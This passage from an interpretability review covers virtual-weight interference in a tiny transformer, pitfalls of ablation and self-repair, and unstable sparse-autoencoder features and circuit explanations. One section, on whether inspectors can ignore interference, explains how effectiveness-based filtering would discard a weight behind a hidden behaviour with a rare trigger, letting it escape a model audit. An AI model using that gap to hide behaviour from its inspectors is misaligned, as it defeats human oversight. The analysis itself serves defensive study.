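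For the feature that names games, many more of the top connections made sense after this adjustment. But many connections with tiny weights also rose to the top, so the ranking depended heavily on which features occur together and less on the weights. The method also misses inhibition. For example, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people suppress features for being unable to answer. If a feature for Michael Jordan always switched one of these off, the two would never be active together and their connection would score 0, even though it helps explain why the model answers.

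Another way to reduce interference is to study a narrow subject. Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems, and most of the virtual weights between these features made sense. For example, features for a number ending in 5 receive input from features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. This is close to what Olah hoped for, because each connection holds for every such sum and a reader can understand it from the labels of the two features it connects. But researchers still have to choose the subject and run the model on examples to find the features.

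*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) analyses features in the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models without using any text. It looks only at their connections to other parts of the model, then checks the predicted effects by switching features off. About a quarter of the features directly predict output words. Their connections to those words are the easiest to interpret, because one end is a word and needs no label.

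### A small language model written out in full

The most detailed test so far uses a model small enough for researchers to list all its virtual weights. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters on English text and computer code. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and added a correction for the transcoder's errors. They then calculated every direct connection between input tokens, text positions, features and output tokens, including those through the four attention heads. This gave about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 for each original parameter. Interference is unavoidable because all of them pass through a residual stream of only 256 dimensions.

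The researchers scored each weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. For a weight $w$ that acts directly on the score of an output token $j$, they estimate this as

$$\tfrac12\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j(1-p_j)\big],$$

where $s$ is the activation of the weight's source and $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives the token. Suppose the source has activation 1. A weight of 2 to a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of about 0.000002. A weight of 0.5 to a token with a probability of 0.3 scores about 0.026, which is 13,000 times as much. A large weight therefore does almost nothing if the rest of the model has already ruled out the token that it promotes.

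A weight's helpfulness is how much the model's error rises, on average, when someone removes the weight. For the same kind of weight, the change on one token of text is

$$\ln\!\big(1 - p_j(1-e^{-sw})\big) + \begin{cases} sw & \text{if } j \text{ comes next}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If $sw$ is 1 and $p_j$ is 0.1, removing the weight raises the error by about 0.935 when $j$ comes next and lowers it by about 0.065 when another token does. If $sw$ and $p_j$ always had these values, the weight would lower the average error as long as $j$ came next more than about 6.5% of the time.

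The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model correctly predicts the final "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to an output token promotes "utions" instead. This token never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight can only make the model's predictions worse. The weight has little influence because other parts of the model make "utions" very unlikely. It is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". The two continuations with the highest effectiveness are "T" and "E", and the others near the top are also plausible endings in capital letters.

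The correct answer, "E", also depends on several parts of the model together. It wins because the direct path from the current token and its position, the attention heads, and the MLP all give it a fairly high score. Individually, the direct path scores "Mrs" highest, the attention heads score "ely" highest, and the MLP scores "ATION" highest.

Large weights can also be useful. The largest weights from one feature for Chinese text go to a Chinese full stop and pieces of Chinese characters, and these weights are quite helpful. But the largest weights from a feature for word endings in French and other European languages promote Arabic script, which doesn't help. Ranking that feature's weights by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down, but some harmful weights remain near the top.

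One feature is active on line breaks in computer code. Attention heads activate it when they detect signs of code, such as the word "public", in the preceding text. They do this for spaces as well as line breaks, but strong negative weights from spaces keep the feature inactive there. The weight from the line break itself is small. The feature's largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but the same positions also affect it through the attention heads, and the two effects nearly cancel. Someone who looked only at the large positive weights would wrongly conclude that the feature responds to certain places in a document.

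### How much the model can do without

Turner and colleagues then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective, and measured in nats how much its error on new text rose. A rise of 0.01 nats means the model typically gives the correct next token about 1% less probability.

| Virtual weights removed | Rise in error, in nats |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.00015 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

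Removing the smallest weights first did far more damage. The most effective weights were nearly all helpful. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective helpful weight in each family was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. The errors that remain after training are apparently mostly in the less influential connections.

Even so, the model depends on a great many weights. Its performance suffered badly when the researchers removed 99% of them, which left about as many weights as the original model has parameters. The researchers also estimated how helpful 7,765 randomly chosen weights were on a billion tokens and found that 47.6% were helpful on average. That figure could mislead, because weights that make almost no difference will seem helpful or harmful by chance. But when they counted only the statistically clear cases, tens of percent were still helpful, which amounts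 to tens of millions of weights in a model with one layer.

Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the weights, about 8 million, provide 90% of the total helpfulness, and that 13.6%, about 45 million, provide 99%. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, so removing all the other weights at once could do more harm than estimated.

Turner and colleagues doubt that a better score would leave a much smaller set of weights. They think the problem is the basis, meaning the choice of tokens and features as the parts to connect. Suppose any of 100 tokens can end a word and any of another 100 can begin one. Connecting each ending directly to each beginning takes 10,000 weights, all of which could be helpful. Describing the model with an intermediate feature for "a word has just ended" reduces the number to 200. The researchers have not found a basis that simplifies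 the whole model like this. They add that the transcoder has some polysemantic features and that the attention heads probably each have several functions.

### What this means for the three positions

The small model is a counterexample to the simplest version of Olah's position, that a reader who has the right features can interpret each weight between them on its own. The input and output tokens of a language model are known exactly, so a badly chosen feature can't explain the weight from "IN" to "utions". A weaker claim still holds, that many of the strongest connections make sense on their own after filtering by effectiveness, and that some features need no filtering.

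Holists can point out that a weight's effectiveness depends on the probability $p_j$, which depends on every other path through the model and on the text being processed. But this shows only that a weight's importance depends on the whole network. The weight from "IN" to "utions" raises the score of "utions" by the same amount wherever "IN" is the current token, though the increase doesn't always make a difference. The line-break feature is better evidence that connections need context, because its position weights are misleading without the weights that cancel them. Even there, the researchers explained the feature with a few groups of connections, which fits molecularism better than holism.

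People who want to make new parts can agree with Turner and colleagues that the basis causes the problem. However, the pieces that parameter decomposition produces also communicate through the residual stream, and Turner and colleagues expect the virtual weights between them to contain similar interference. Sparse training addresses the problem earlier, by limiting the number of connections while the model learns. Gao and colleagues prefer it partly because circuits drawn between features that researchers choose afterwards may reflect that choice as well as how the model works. *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes a method halfway between the two, which trains a transcoder so that each feature depends on only a few earlier ones. The first results were moderately encouraging, but the method still relied on an ordinary, densely connected transcoder to determine which features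 should be active.

### Whether an inspector can ignore interference

Olah and colleagues suggest that the ability to analyse a whole network may depend on whether inspectors can ignore interference weights. They think inspectors can quite likely ignore these weights when checking whether a model has harmful aims, or that the weights at least matter much less than real ones. But they are not fully convinced, and say the idea needs serious scrutiny. One argument for it is that a plan to deceive people would probably need many connections that work together, which accidental overlaps are unlikely to supply.

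The idea is much less safe when someone is trying to make the model fail. Changes to an image too slight for a person to notice can make a network misclassify it, and interference may be one reason. Overlaps that are harmless on ordinary inputs can add up when an input combines features in unusual ways. If 100 features each contribute a false reading of 0.01, the total is 1. In toy networks, Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to such changes more than tripled as superposition developed.

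Later experiments support this link. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained toy networks to resist these changes and found that the average overlap between features fell by about half. In ResNet18, an image network, they found only indirect evidence, because nobody can measure or control superposition directly in a real model. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, showed that superposition is enough to make simple artificial networks vulnerable, and they found the predicted pattern of errors in image classifiers. They do not claim superposition is the only cause.

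Filtering by effectiveness could also remove real weights that matter to an inspector, because the score is an average over ordinary text. Suppose a hidden behaviour depends on a weight that changes the model's predictions by 0.1 nats, but only on one token in a billion. Its average effectiveness would be $10^{-10}$ nats. Turner and colleagues used a cutoff of about $1.3 \times 10^{-10}$ to remove 70% of the weights, and this weight would be among those removed. Their scores came from about 537 million tokens, which might not include the trigger. An inspector could rescore the weights on texts that resemble a suspected danger, but would first have to know which danger to look for.

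## What switching off one part can show

The study of the tiny language model evaluated each virtual weight partly by how much the model's error rose without it. Researchers use the same test, called ablation, on neurons, attention heads and whole layers. They switch a component off and treat the drop in performance as a measure of what it does. But the size of the drop also depends on the components that are still on.

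Suppose two units, $a$ and $b$, both have activation 1 on every input that matters, and the output is

$$y = \min(1,\ a + b).$$

A network outputs 1 when two of its units are both on. Removing either unit leaves the output at 1, and removing both reduces it to 0. Someone who removes only one unit at a time will conclude that neither contributes to the output, although nothing else produces it.

A third unit, $c$, also has activation 1, but its outgoing weights are all 0, so removing it changes nothing either. The gradient is 0 for both $a$ and $c$, because $a + b$ is 2 and a slight change in $a$ still leaves the output at 1. So $a$ and $c$ have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect, even though $a$ is half of a redundant pair and $c$ is useless. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that this can happen whenever a score uses only such measurements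 of single components in the intact network. Inputs on which only one unit of the redundant pair is active would distinguish $a$ from $c$, but there may be none.

The example doesn't show that $a$ has no meaning of its own, because $a$ adds 1 to a sum whatever $b$ is doing. Only the effect of that addition on the output depends on $b$.

### Naming a part after what breaks

An ablation can also mislead when it does have an effect. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, an early home computer chip that engineers already understand completely. Other researchers had photographed the chip and reconstructed all the connections between its 3,510 transistors, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it running the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

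They disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game. The reasoning common in studies of brain damage would label these "Donkey Kong transistors" or "Space Invaders transistors".

Jonas and Kording call that conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors make up simple devices such as adders, which aren't specific to any game. One game may need a certain adder to start while the other two don't, and a fourth might need it too. The label "Donkey Kong transistor" names a behaviour that fails without the part, but not the operation the part performs. The experimenters had the full wiring diagram and could repeat any test exactly, so the mistake didn't come from poor data. Jonas and Kording think switching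 off transistors would have been more informative if the processor had been repeating a single mathematical operation, because a failure would then have pointed to one function.

The study is evidence against naming a part after what stops working when it is switched off, but not against local meaning. An engineer can say what a transistor in an adder does without mentioning any game, though the description does refer to the adder's other transistors, as molecularism predicts.

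Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found something similar in five language models. For each of six tasks, including addition and school science questions, they identified the attention heads and MLP blocks that seemed to matter most, then removed them. Removing the components chosen for a different task lowered accuracy nearly as much. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method of choosing components and 5.4 with another. The chosen MLP blocks were largely the same across tasks, like the transistors whose removal stopped every game.

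Individual neurons were more specific to a task. Removing the neurons important to one task hurt that task far more than removing those important to another. But the neurons that were important in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of the important neurons in any one example, compared with 78 to 89% for heads and blocks. So a label such as "addition" was too broad for the heads and blocks, and it applied consistently to few neurons.

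### Selective units that seem not to matter

The dispute over single-unit ablation began with image networks. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether the units that respond to one class of image are the ones a network relies on. They measured a unit's selectivity as

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

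where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation on its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on the other classes. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5.

Morcos and colleagues then removed units and measured how much performance fell. In a network for handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity was almost unrelated to its importance, with a correlation of 0.095. In networks for small colour photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. They suggested that a network may not need selective units to perform well.

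Redundancy offers another explanation. If ten units respond to cats, removing one may do little harm. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) confirmed that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance when one compares units from different layers. But removing more and more units within one layer of a ReLU network revealed a positive correlation between selectivity and performance. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) names reliance on single-unit ablation as a possible reason for such conflicting results. It adds that ablation tests only what a trained network uses, not whether the network had to learn selective units.

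### Compensation in language models

When one component of a language model is ablated, the remaining components can change what they contribute. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a seven-billion-weight model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they calculated how much its output added directly to the score of the model's top answer. They then replaced that output with the layer's output on other prompts and measured how far the score fell.

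The top answer's score usually fell by less than the layer's direct contribution, although one would expect it to fall by at least that much, since later layers also lose information they might need. After the loss of one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some late MLPs, which normally push the top answer's score down, pushed it down less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. This happened even though the model's developers had not used dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training to make it robust.

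In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for the same effect by removing single attention heads in models from several families, using up to a million tokens of ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, and removing the head lowers that score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for 0.3. They found this self-repair for many heads in later layers. It was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, and on some tokens the model did better without the head.

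Some of this repair happens without another component taking over. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score of 10, so removing it should leave 9. The final normalization layer divides the stream by its size. If removing the head makes the stream 5% smaller, the score becomes 9/0.95, or about 9.5, and about half of the loss disappears. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalization makes up for 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

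Rushing and Nanda also found neurons that partly cancel what earlier components write. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Removing the head also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by only $0.3x$. Rushing and Nanda say it becomes unclear what the "true effect" of such a head is. Both numbers are correct, but $x$ is the head's own contribution, while $0.3x$ also includes the response of the rest of the network, so a report that gives only one is incomplete.

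### Backups that were active all along

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation, the kind of cancellation just described. Rushing and Nanda had thought a single explanation unlikely. Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers adjusted these core neurons by degrees, using a setting $\lambda$, instead of only switching them off. At $\lambda = 1$ a neuron has its normal activation, at $\lambda = -1$ it has the activation it would have on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and at $\lambda = 0$ it is halfway between.

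Within this range, the contribution of a later component $r$ to the correct verdict was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Suppose $\text{own}_r$ is 0.5 and $\gamma_r$ is −2. The component then contributes −1.5 in the normal model, 0.5 at the midpoint and 2.5 when the core neuron is reversed. It follows the same rule in all three cases, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. Someone who measured only the normal and reversed cases would see it switch from opposing the correct answer to supporting it, and might mistake it for a backup that had switched on.

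Of the 81 later components the researchers tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of those, 52 were counterweights and the other 16 passed the signal on. Lines fitted to three settings also predicted the settings in between fairly well. The researchers could estimate from the weights alone which components would respond most strongly, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. These results fit molecularism well, because a counterweight's contribution changes sign when another neuron changes, but its role stays the same and depends mainly on one or two identifiable neurons. However, the evidence covers only one task and one position in the text, and the researchers selected components whose weights promote or suppress words about truth.

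Other cases look more like real backups. GPT-2 Small can complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. The right name normally leads the wrong one by 2.57, and Gong and colleagues found that removing all three heads changed this lead by only 0.28. Earlier researchers had identified eight backup heads for this task. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

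The word "backup" seems to cover several roles. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, tested the backup heads individually. Removing the name movers increased one head's effect from 0.05 to 0.31 and changed another from hurting the right answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24, but three heads had about the same effect either way. On the same task, Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test followed their rule, all as counterweights. So standing opposition explains a good deal of self-repair, but probably not all of it.

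### What to put in place of the missing part

An ablated component still has to output something. Researchers may set its activation to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on some other input. Ahmad and colleagues point out that each choice amounts to a particular setting of $\lambda$, which the experimenter usually doesn't know. If $v$ is the replacement value, $m$ is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two matching statements, and $\Delta$ is its activation on the other statement minus its activation on this one, then

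$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

If a neuron has activation 3 on a true statement and 1 on the false version, then $m$ is 2 and $\Delta$ is −2, so setting the neuron to zero gives $\lambda = -2$. This reverses the neuron's signal and doubles its strength instead of removing it. On another pair, with activations of 3 and 2.5, setting the same neuron to zero gives $\lambda = -11$, so the same intervention disturbs the model very differently on the two pairs.

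No single replacement for a part's output is always the least disruptive. Rushing and Nanda found that replacing a helpful head's output with zeros could change the size of the residual stream so much that the correct token's score rose. In the image networks that Morcos and colleagues studied, averages did more damage than zeros.

Some conclusions don't depend on the replacement value. Li and Subramani found that the larger components were not specific to a task, whether they used zeros or averages. Researchers also have to choose replacement values when they keep a small circuit and switch off everything else. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, used zeros to do this in a model built like GPT-2 Small. Eight components at the position of the prediction were enough to produce the same token as the intact model. Eight random components were not enough on any of 115 predictions. This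 shows what the eight selected components can do when the others at that position output zero, which doesn't happen in the intact model.

Replacing a component's values with those from another input lets researchers choose what to change. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model completing "The Colosseum is in". Swapping in activations from "The Louvre is in" helps locate the parts that deal with the landmark, while swapping in activations from the Italian version of the sentence helps locate the parts that record the language. Setting a component to zero would disturb both kinds of information.

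A swap can reveal only parts that respond to the difference between the two inputs. If a researcher replaces Angela Merkel with Joe Biden in a sentence about who leads which country, any component that only registers "the answer is a country" has the same activation both times and will seem irrelevant. In the name-mover task, some heads help by detecting that "John" appears twice. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues took replacement values from a sentence with three different names, those heads ranked among the most important. When the values came from a sentence that only exchanged the two names, so that one still appeared twice, several of those heads dropped out of the top 26.

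### Removing parts and putting them back

Researchers can also run the model on an altered input that spoils the behaviour, then restore one component's original activation and see whether the behaviour returns. In the network with output $\min(1, a + b)$, restoring $a$ alone when $a$ and $b$ are both off raises the output from 0 to 1. This reveals an effect that switching off $a$ doesn't show while $b$ is still on.

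If the output needs both units, removing either one changes the output, but restoring only one after both have been removed does not. The table gives the change in output when $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1.

| Output | Removing $a$ while $b$ is on | Restoring $a$ while $b$ is off |
|---|---|---|
| $\min(1, a+b)$: either is enough | 0 | 1 |
| $\max(0, a+b-1)$: both are needed | 1 | 0 |
| $a+b$: each adds its share | 1 | 1 |

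The difference between the two columns measures how $a$ interacts with the rest of the network. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found large differences in real models. For one of the name movers in GPT-2 Small, restoring the head had an effect of 2.575, while removing it had an effect of only 0.294. In a larger version of GPT-2, the two tests' rankings of all the heads had a correlation of only 0.15. The tests agreed much better when the two inputs were very similar, because the interaction shrinks when the activations change little. It also vanishes if the later layers respond linearly.

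*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two tests to sort connections into the three types in the table. If only removal reveals a connection, it belongs to a group whose members are all needed. If only restoration reveals it, it is one of several alternatives, any one of which is enough. In the paper's experiments, the alternatives were usually backup routes for the same function, while connections that were all needed tended to join different functions.

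Removing whole sets of components is more thorough, but there are too many sets to try. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 groups of three and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ sets of all sizes. Gong and colleagues therefore start with a group already known to matter, the three name movers. They measure every other head's effect with the group present and with it removed, and look for heads whose effect grows. This method ranked a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best of the usual scores from the intact model and 50% for guessing. When they instead removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the method was detecting backups for the name movers in particular. However, it requires knowing in advance which group to remove.

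Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing all 144 heads lowered the right name's lead by 3.68, less than the loss of about 4.75 from removing only the 26 heads of the known circuit. The other 118 heads raise the lead by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but lower it by 1.08 when the circuit has been removed. A holist could cite this as a case where the contribution of most of the model's heads depends on the others. But some of this dependence has a short explanation. For instance, two heads that favour the wrong name do only about half as much harm once one particular earlier head is removed. Nobody has shown that the rest can be explained as briefly.

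### Testing a whole explanation

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend single swaps for finding candidate components, and a different test for checking the finished explanation. In their hypothetical example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". The proposed explanation is that one attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and promotes "Prize". A researcher can leave only the three connections in this explanation unchanged and replace the activations on every other path with activations from random words. If the model still produces "Prize", those connections are enough. A method called causal scrubbing extends the idea by swapping activations wherever the explanation implies that a swap should make no difference. The adversarial ablation that the six-piece account of "her" failed is a related but stricter test.

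An explanation can pass this kind of test and still miss redundancy. In a network with output $\min(1, a+b)$, the explanation "$a$ produces the output" passes because the output stays at 1 when the researcher removes everything except $a$. The researcher must also remove $a$ alone to see that the output still stays at 1, which shows that $b$ can produce it too. Chen and colleagues call an explanation faithful if its parts can perform the task by themselves and complete if the model fails without them, so this explanation is faithful but incomplete.

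*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out what researchers may conclude from such experiments. If changing a component changes the behaviour, the component is causally relevant, at least for the inputs and replacement values used. That doesn't establish its causal role, meaning the operation it performs. To support a claim about a role, researchers should say in advance which later quantities ought to change, how, and which ought to stay the same. For example, the claim that a transistor carries a digit in an adder predicts particular wrong sums in any program that uses the adder, while the claim that it is for *Donkey Kong* predicts only that one game will fail.

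Hu and colleagues take one of their warnings from research on zebra finches. When experimenters briefly silenced one brain region, they disrupted the birds' singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recovered their song. The brief silencing had also upset other regions that depended on the silenced one. A language model's weights stay fixed during an ablation, so the model can't recover by learning, and the ablation may show only the immediate disruption.

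To work out how several parts fit together, researchers need a planned series of interventions. When a mouse prepares a movement, matching areas in both halves of its brain are active. Each half might sustain this activity alone, the two might hold duplicate copies, or each might need the other. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the pattern it would have had without the interruption. When they silenced both, the pattern didn't return before the movement was due. Together, these results suggest that either side can keep the plan going and that the connection between the two sides lets one restore the other.

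## Whether meanings survive a different decomposition or a different network

A planned series of interventions can show that an explanation of a network works, but it can't rule out other explanations that work as well. If components have meanings of their own, two researchers who decompose the same network in different ways should find the same meanings. They might also hope to find those meanings in a second network trained on similar data.

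### Dictionaries of different sizes

Anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder has to decide how many features its dictionary will hold. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether some size gives a unique and complete list of features that cannot be divided further. They trained eight dictionaries of between 768 and 98,304 features on one layer of GPT-2 Small, and also compared two public dictionaries for a Gemma 2 model.

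Their first method was to add features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measure how well the result copied the layer's activations. If the copy improved, the feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and if it got worse, the smaller dictionary already had the information, which was now included twice. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure". On text where it was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.589 and the larger one's by 0.293.

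The small dictionaries were therefore incomplete, but the large ones were also flawed, because many of their features were combinations of simpler ones. To show this, the team trained another autoencoder on the 49,152 arrows of a large dictionary instead of on the network's activations. It had to rebuild each arrow from a few of 2,304 simpler ones. It split the arrow for Albert Einstein into arrows for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of the parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The simpler arrows also resembled the features of small dictionaries trained directly on the network.

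The simpler arrows accounted for only 55% of the variation among the larger dictionary's arrows, so "Einstein" may be more than the sum of these parts. A feature can also have a meaning even if it can be divided, just as an atlas can accurately show a country whole on one page and split into counties on the next. But the results count against the idea that a larger dictionary is simply a more complete version of a smaller one. "Germany" might be one entry in a small dictionary but be scattered among many entries in a large one. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and keeping whichever suits the task. They are unsure whether a right list exists, and they did not test dictionaries with millions of features.

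### Dictionaries from different random starts

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the size fixed and changed only the autoencoder's random starting values. Because features come in no particular order, they used an algorithm to pair each feature in one dictionary with one in the other so that the average similarity was as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder's weights, which detect features, and once on the decoder's arrows. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

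By this test, two dictionaries of 32,768 features for a small Pythia model shared 42% of their features, and two of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Some of these features had accurate labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the feature matched with it in another dictionary responded to short strings of letters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only that other dictionary would probably not have found the country-name feature.

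Two dictionaries can share no features and still describe the same thing. Suppose a layer records hue as a direction in a plane, with the hues arranged in a circle. One dictionary might have arrows for red, green and blue, 120 degrees apart, and another might have arrows for yellow, cyan and magenta, halfway between them. Either set can describe any hue, but none of the arrows would count as shared, because each is 60 degrees from the nearest one in the other dictionary, a cosine of 0.5.

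Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found signs that this happens in a real model. They trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, and a feature from one dictionary reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the others. Roughly half the features appeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and roughly a tenth in 5% or fewer. Together, though, these unstable features covered much the same region of the space in every dictionary.

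The researchers reproduced the pattern with artificial data, in which 80 features pointed in many different directions and another 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders found the 80 nearly every time, but the features they found in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. So crowding features into a small region is enough to make them unstable, though there may be other causes in language models too.

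Removing unstable features also did much less damage to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Labels for unstable features were more often about fragments of words. In a version of GPT-2 with random weights, hardly any features were stable, although automatic labels could still score well. Recurrence is therefore a useful check on whether a feature reflects something the network has learned.

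The proportion of features that recur depends on the type of autoencoder. In autoencoders that penalize total activity, 81% of features were stable, compared with 52% in those that keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. However, the autoencoders that penalize total activity reproduced the activations less accurately. Longer training improved stability only up to a point, and about 8% of the features in the main setup were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

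Two dictionaries can reconstruct a layer almost equally well and still have different features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on different amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million activations. For one type of autoencoder on a Gemma 2 model, a dictionary trained on 5 million activations reconstructed the layer almost as well as the reference did, but only 2% of the features closely matched. With 50 million, 29% did. Even when the encoder and decoder pairings gave a feature the same partner, the two could be quite different, as when a feature for medical topics was paired with one for mathematical expressions and computer code.

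Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as the data grows, two dictionaries will converge on the same features if training finds the best solution and there is only one. The hue example has no single best solution if all hues are equally common, because both sets of arrows are then equally good, and no amount of data will change that. Here the plane is a better candidate than any single arrow for a part with a meaning of its own. The features that recur in nearly every dictionary are the best evidence for Olah's position, but they are only some of the features a dictionary contains.

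### Many explanations that pass the same tests

Explanations of how a network computes its answer can vary even more than lists of features. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the same task as the toy network, detecting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Their network had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough to search exhaustively.

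In one search, they tried every smaller circuit inside the network and found 85 that gave the right answer on all the test data. They then labelled each unit in a circuit with a logical operation such as "and" or "or", and kept every set of labels that fitted the activations. They found an average of 536 such sets per circuit, about 45,500 in total.

The toy network shows how one unit can fit two labels. Its first unit takes the values 0, 1, 1, 2. If 1 and 2 both count as "yes", the unit means "at least one input is on". If only 2 counts, it means "both are on". The second label fails in the original network, because the second unit also means "both", and nothing is then left to distinguish no inputs from one. But suppose an engineer adds a copy of the first unit, $h_3$, and shares the outgoing weight between the two:

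$$y = \tfrac12 h_1 + \tfrac12 h_3 - 2h_2$$

Someone could now label $h_1$ "both" and $h_3$ "at least one", and the labels would fit every row of the table, although the two units are identical. An intervention that changes $h_1$ from 1 to 0 when only one input is on lowers the output from 1 to 0.5. If the label "both" were right, the change should make no difference, since "both" is false either way.

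Méloux and colleagues' other search used interventions. They started with an algorithm, looked for units that might hold its intermediate results, and checked whether replacing those units' activations changed the output as it would if the network ran that algorithm. They tried one algorithm that computes "at least one input, but not both" and another that computes "the first input without the second, or the second without the first". Both fitted the network perfectly, in a total of 159 ways. Only the "at least one, but not both" algorithm could fit the original toy network, because that network's hidden units have the same values whichever single input is on and so cannot record which one it is.

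The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks. Choosing the simplest explanation did not solve the problem.

Some of these explanations compete only because the tests were lenient. The first search ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, so two redundant routes to the same answer would count as rival explanations, although a complete explanation would include both. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal reason for leaving a component out. This objection applies less to the second search, because its explanations had passed intervention tests. Nobody can search a language model this way, but the problem may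 well persist in larger networks. In a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

One reply is that an explanation need not be unique as long as it lets people predict and control what the network does. Méloux and colleagues discuss this view and compare it to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics start from different quantities and make the same predictions. Williams and colleagues likewise reject the search for one true decomposition. A biologist may treat a neuron's firing as a single step in one explanation and as a mechanism of ion channels in another, and neither level is the real one. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention.

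The reply works well when one description can be translated into another. In the toy network, a researcher can describe the hidden layer by its count and "both", or by "at least one" and "both". The equation $a = h_1 - h_2$ converts between the two descriptions, and they imply the same result for every possible intervention. The same is true of a description in terms of red, green and blue and one in terms of yellow, cyan and magenta.

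Méloux and colleagues' explanations, by contrast, describe the same behaviour at the same level of detail but attribute different operations to the network. If two of them predict different results for an intervention, an experiment can decide between them. If their predictions always match, an engineer has no practical reason to choose. An inspector usually has several explanations that have passed every test so far but might make different predictions for untried inputs. Keeping more than one would then be useful, because the inputs on which they differ are the ones to test next.

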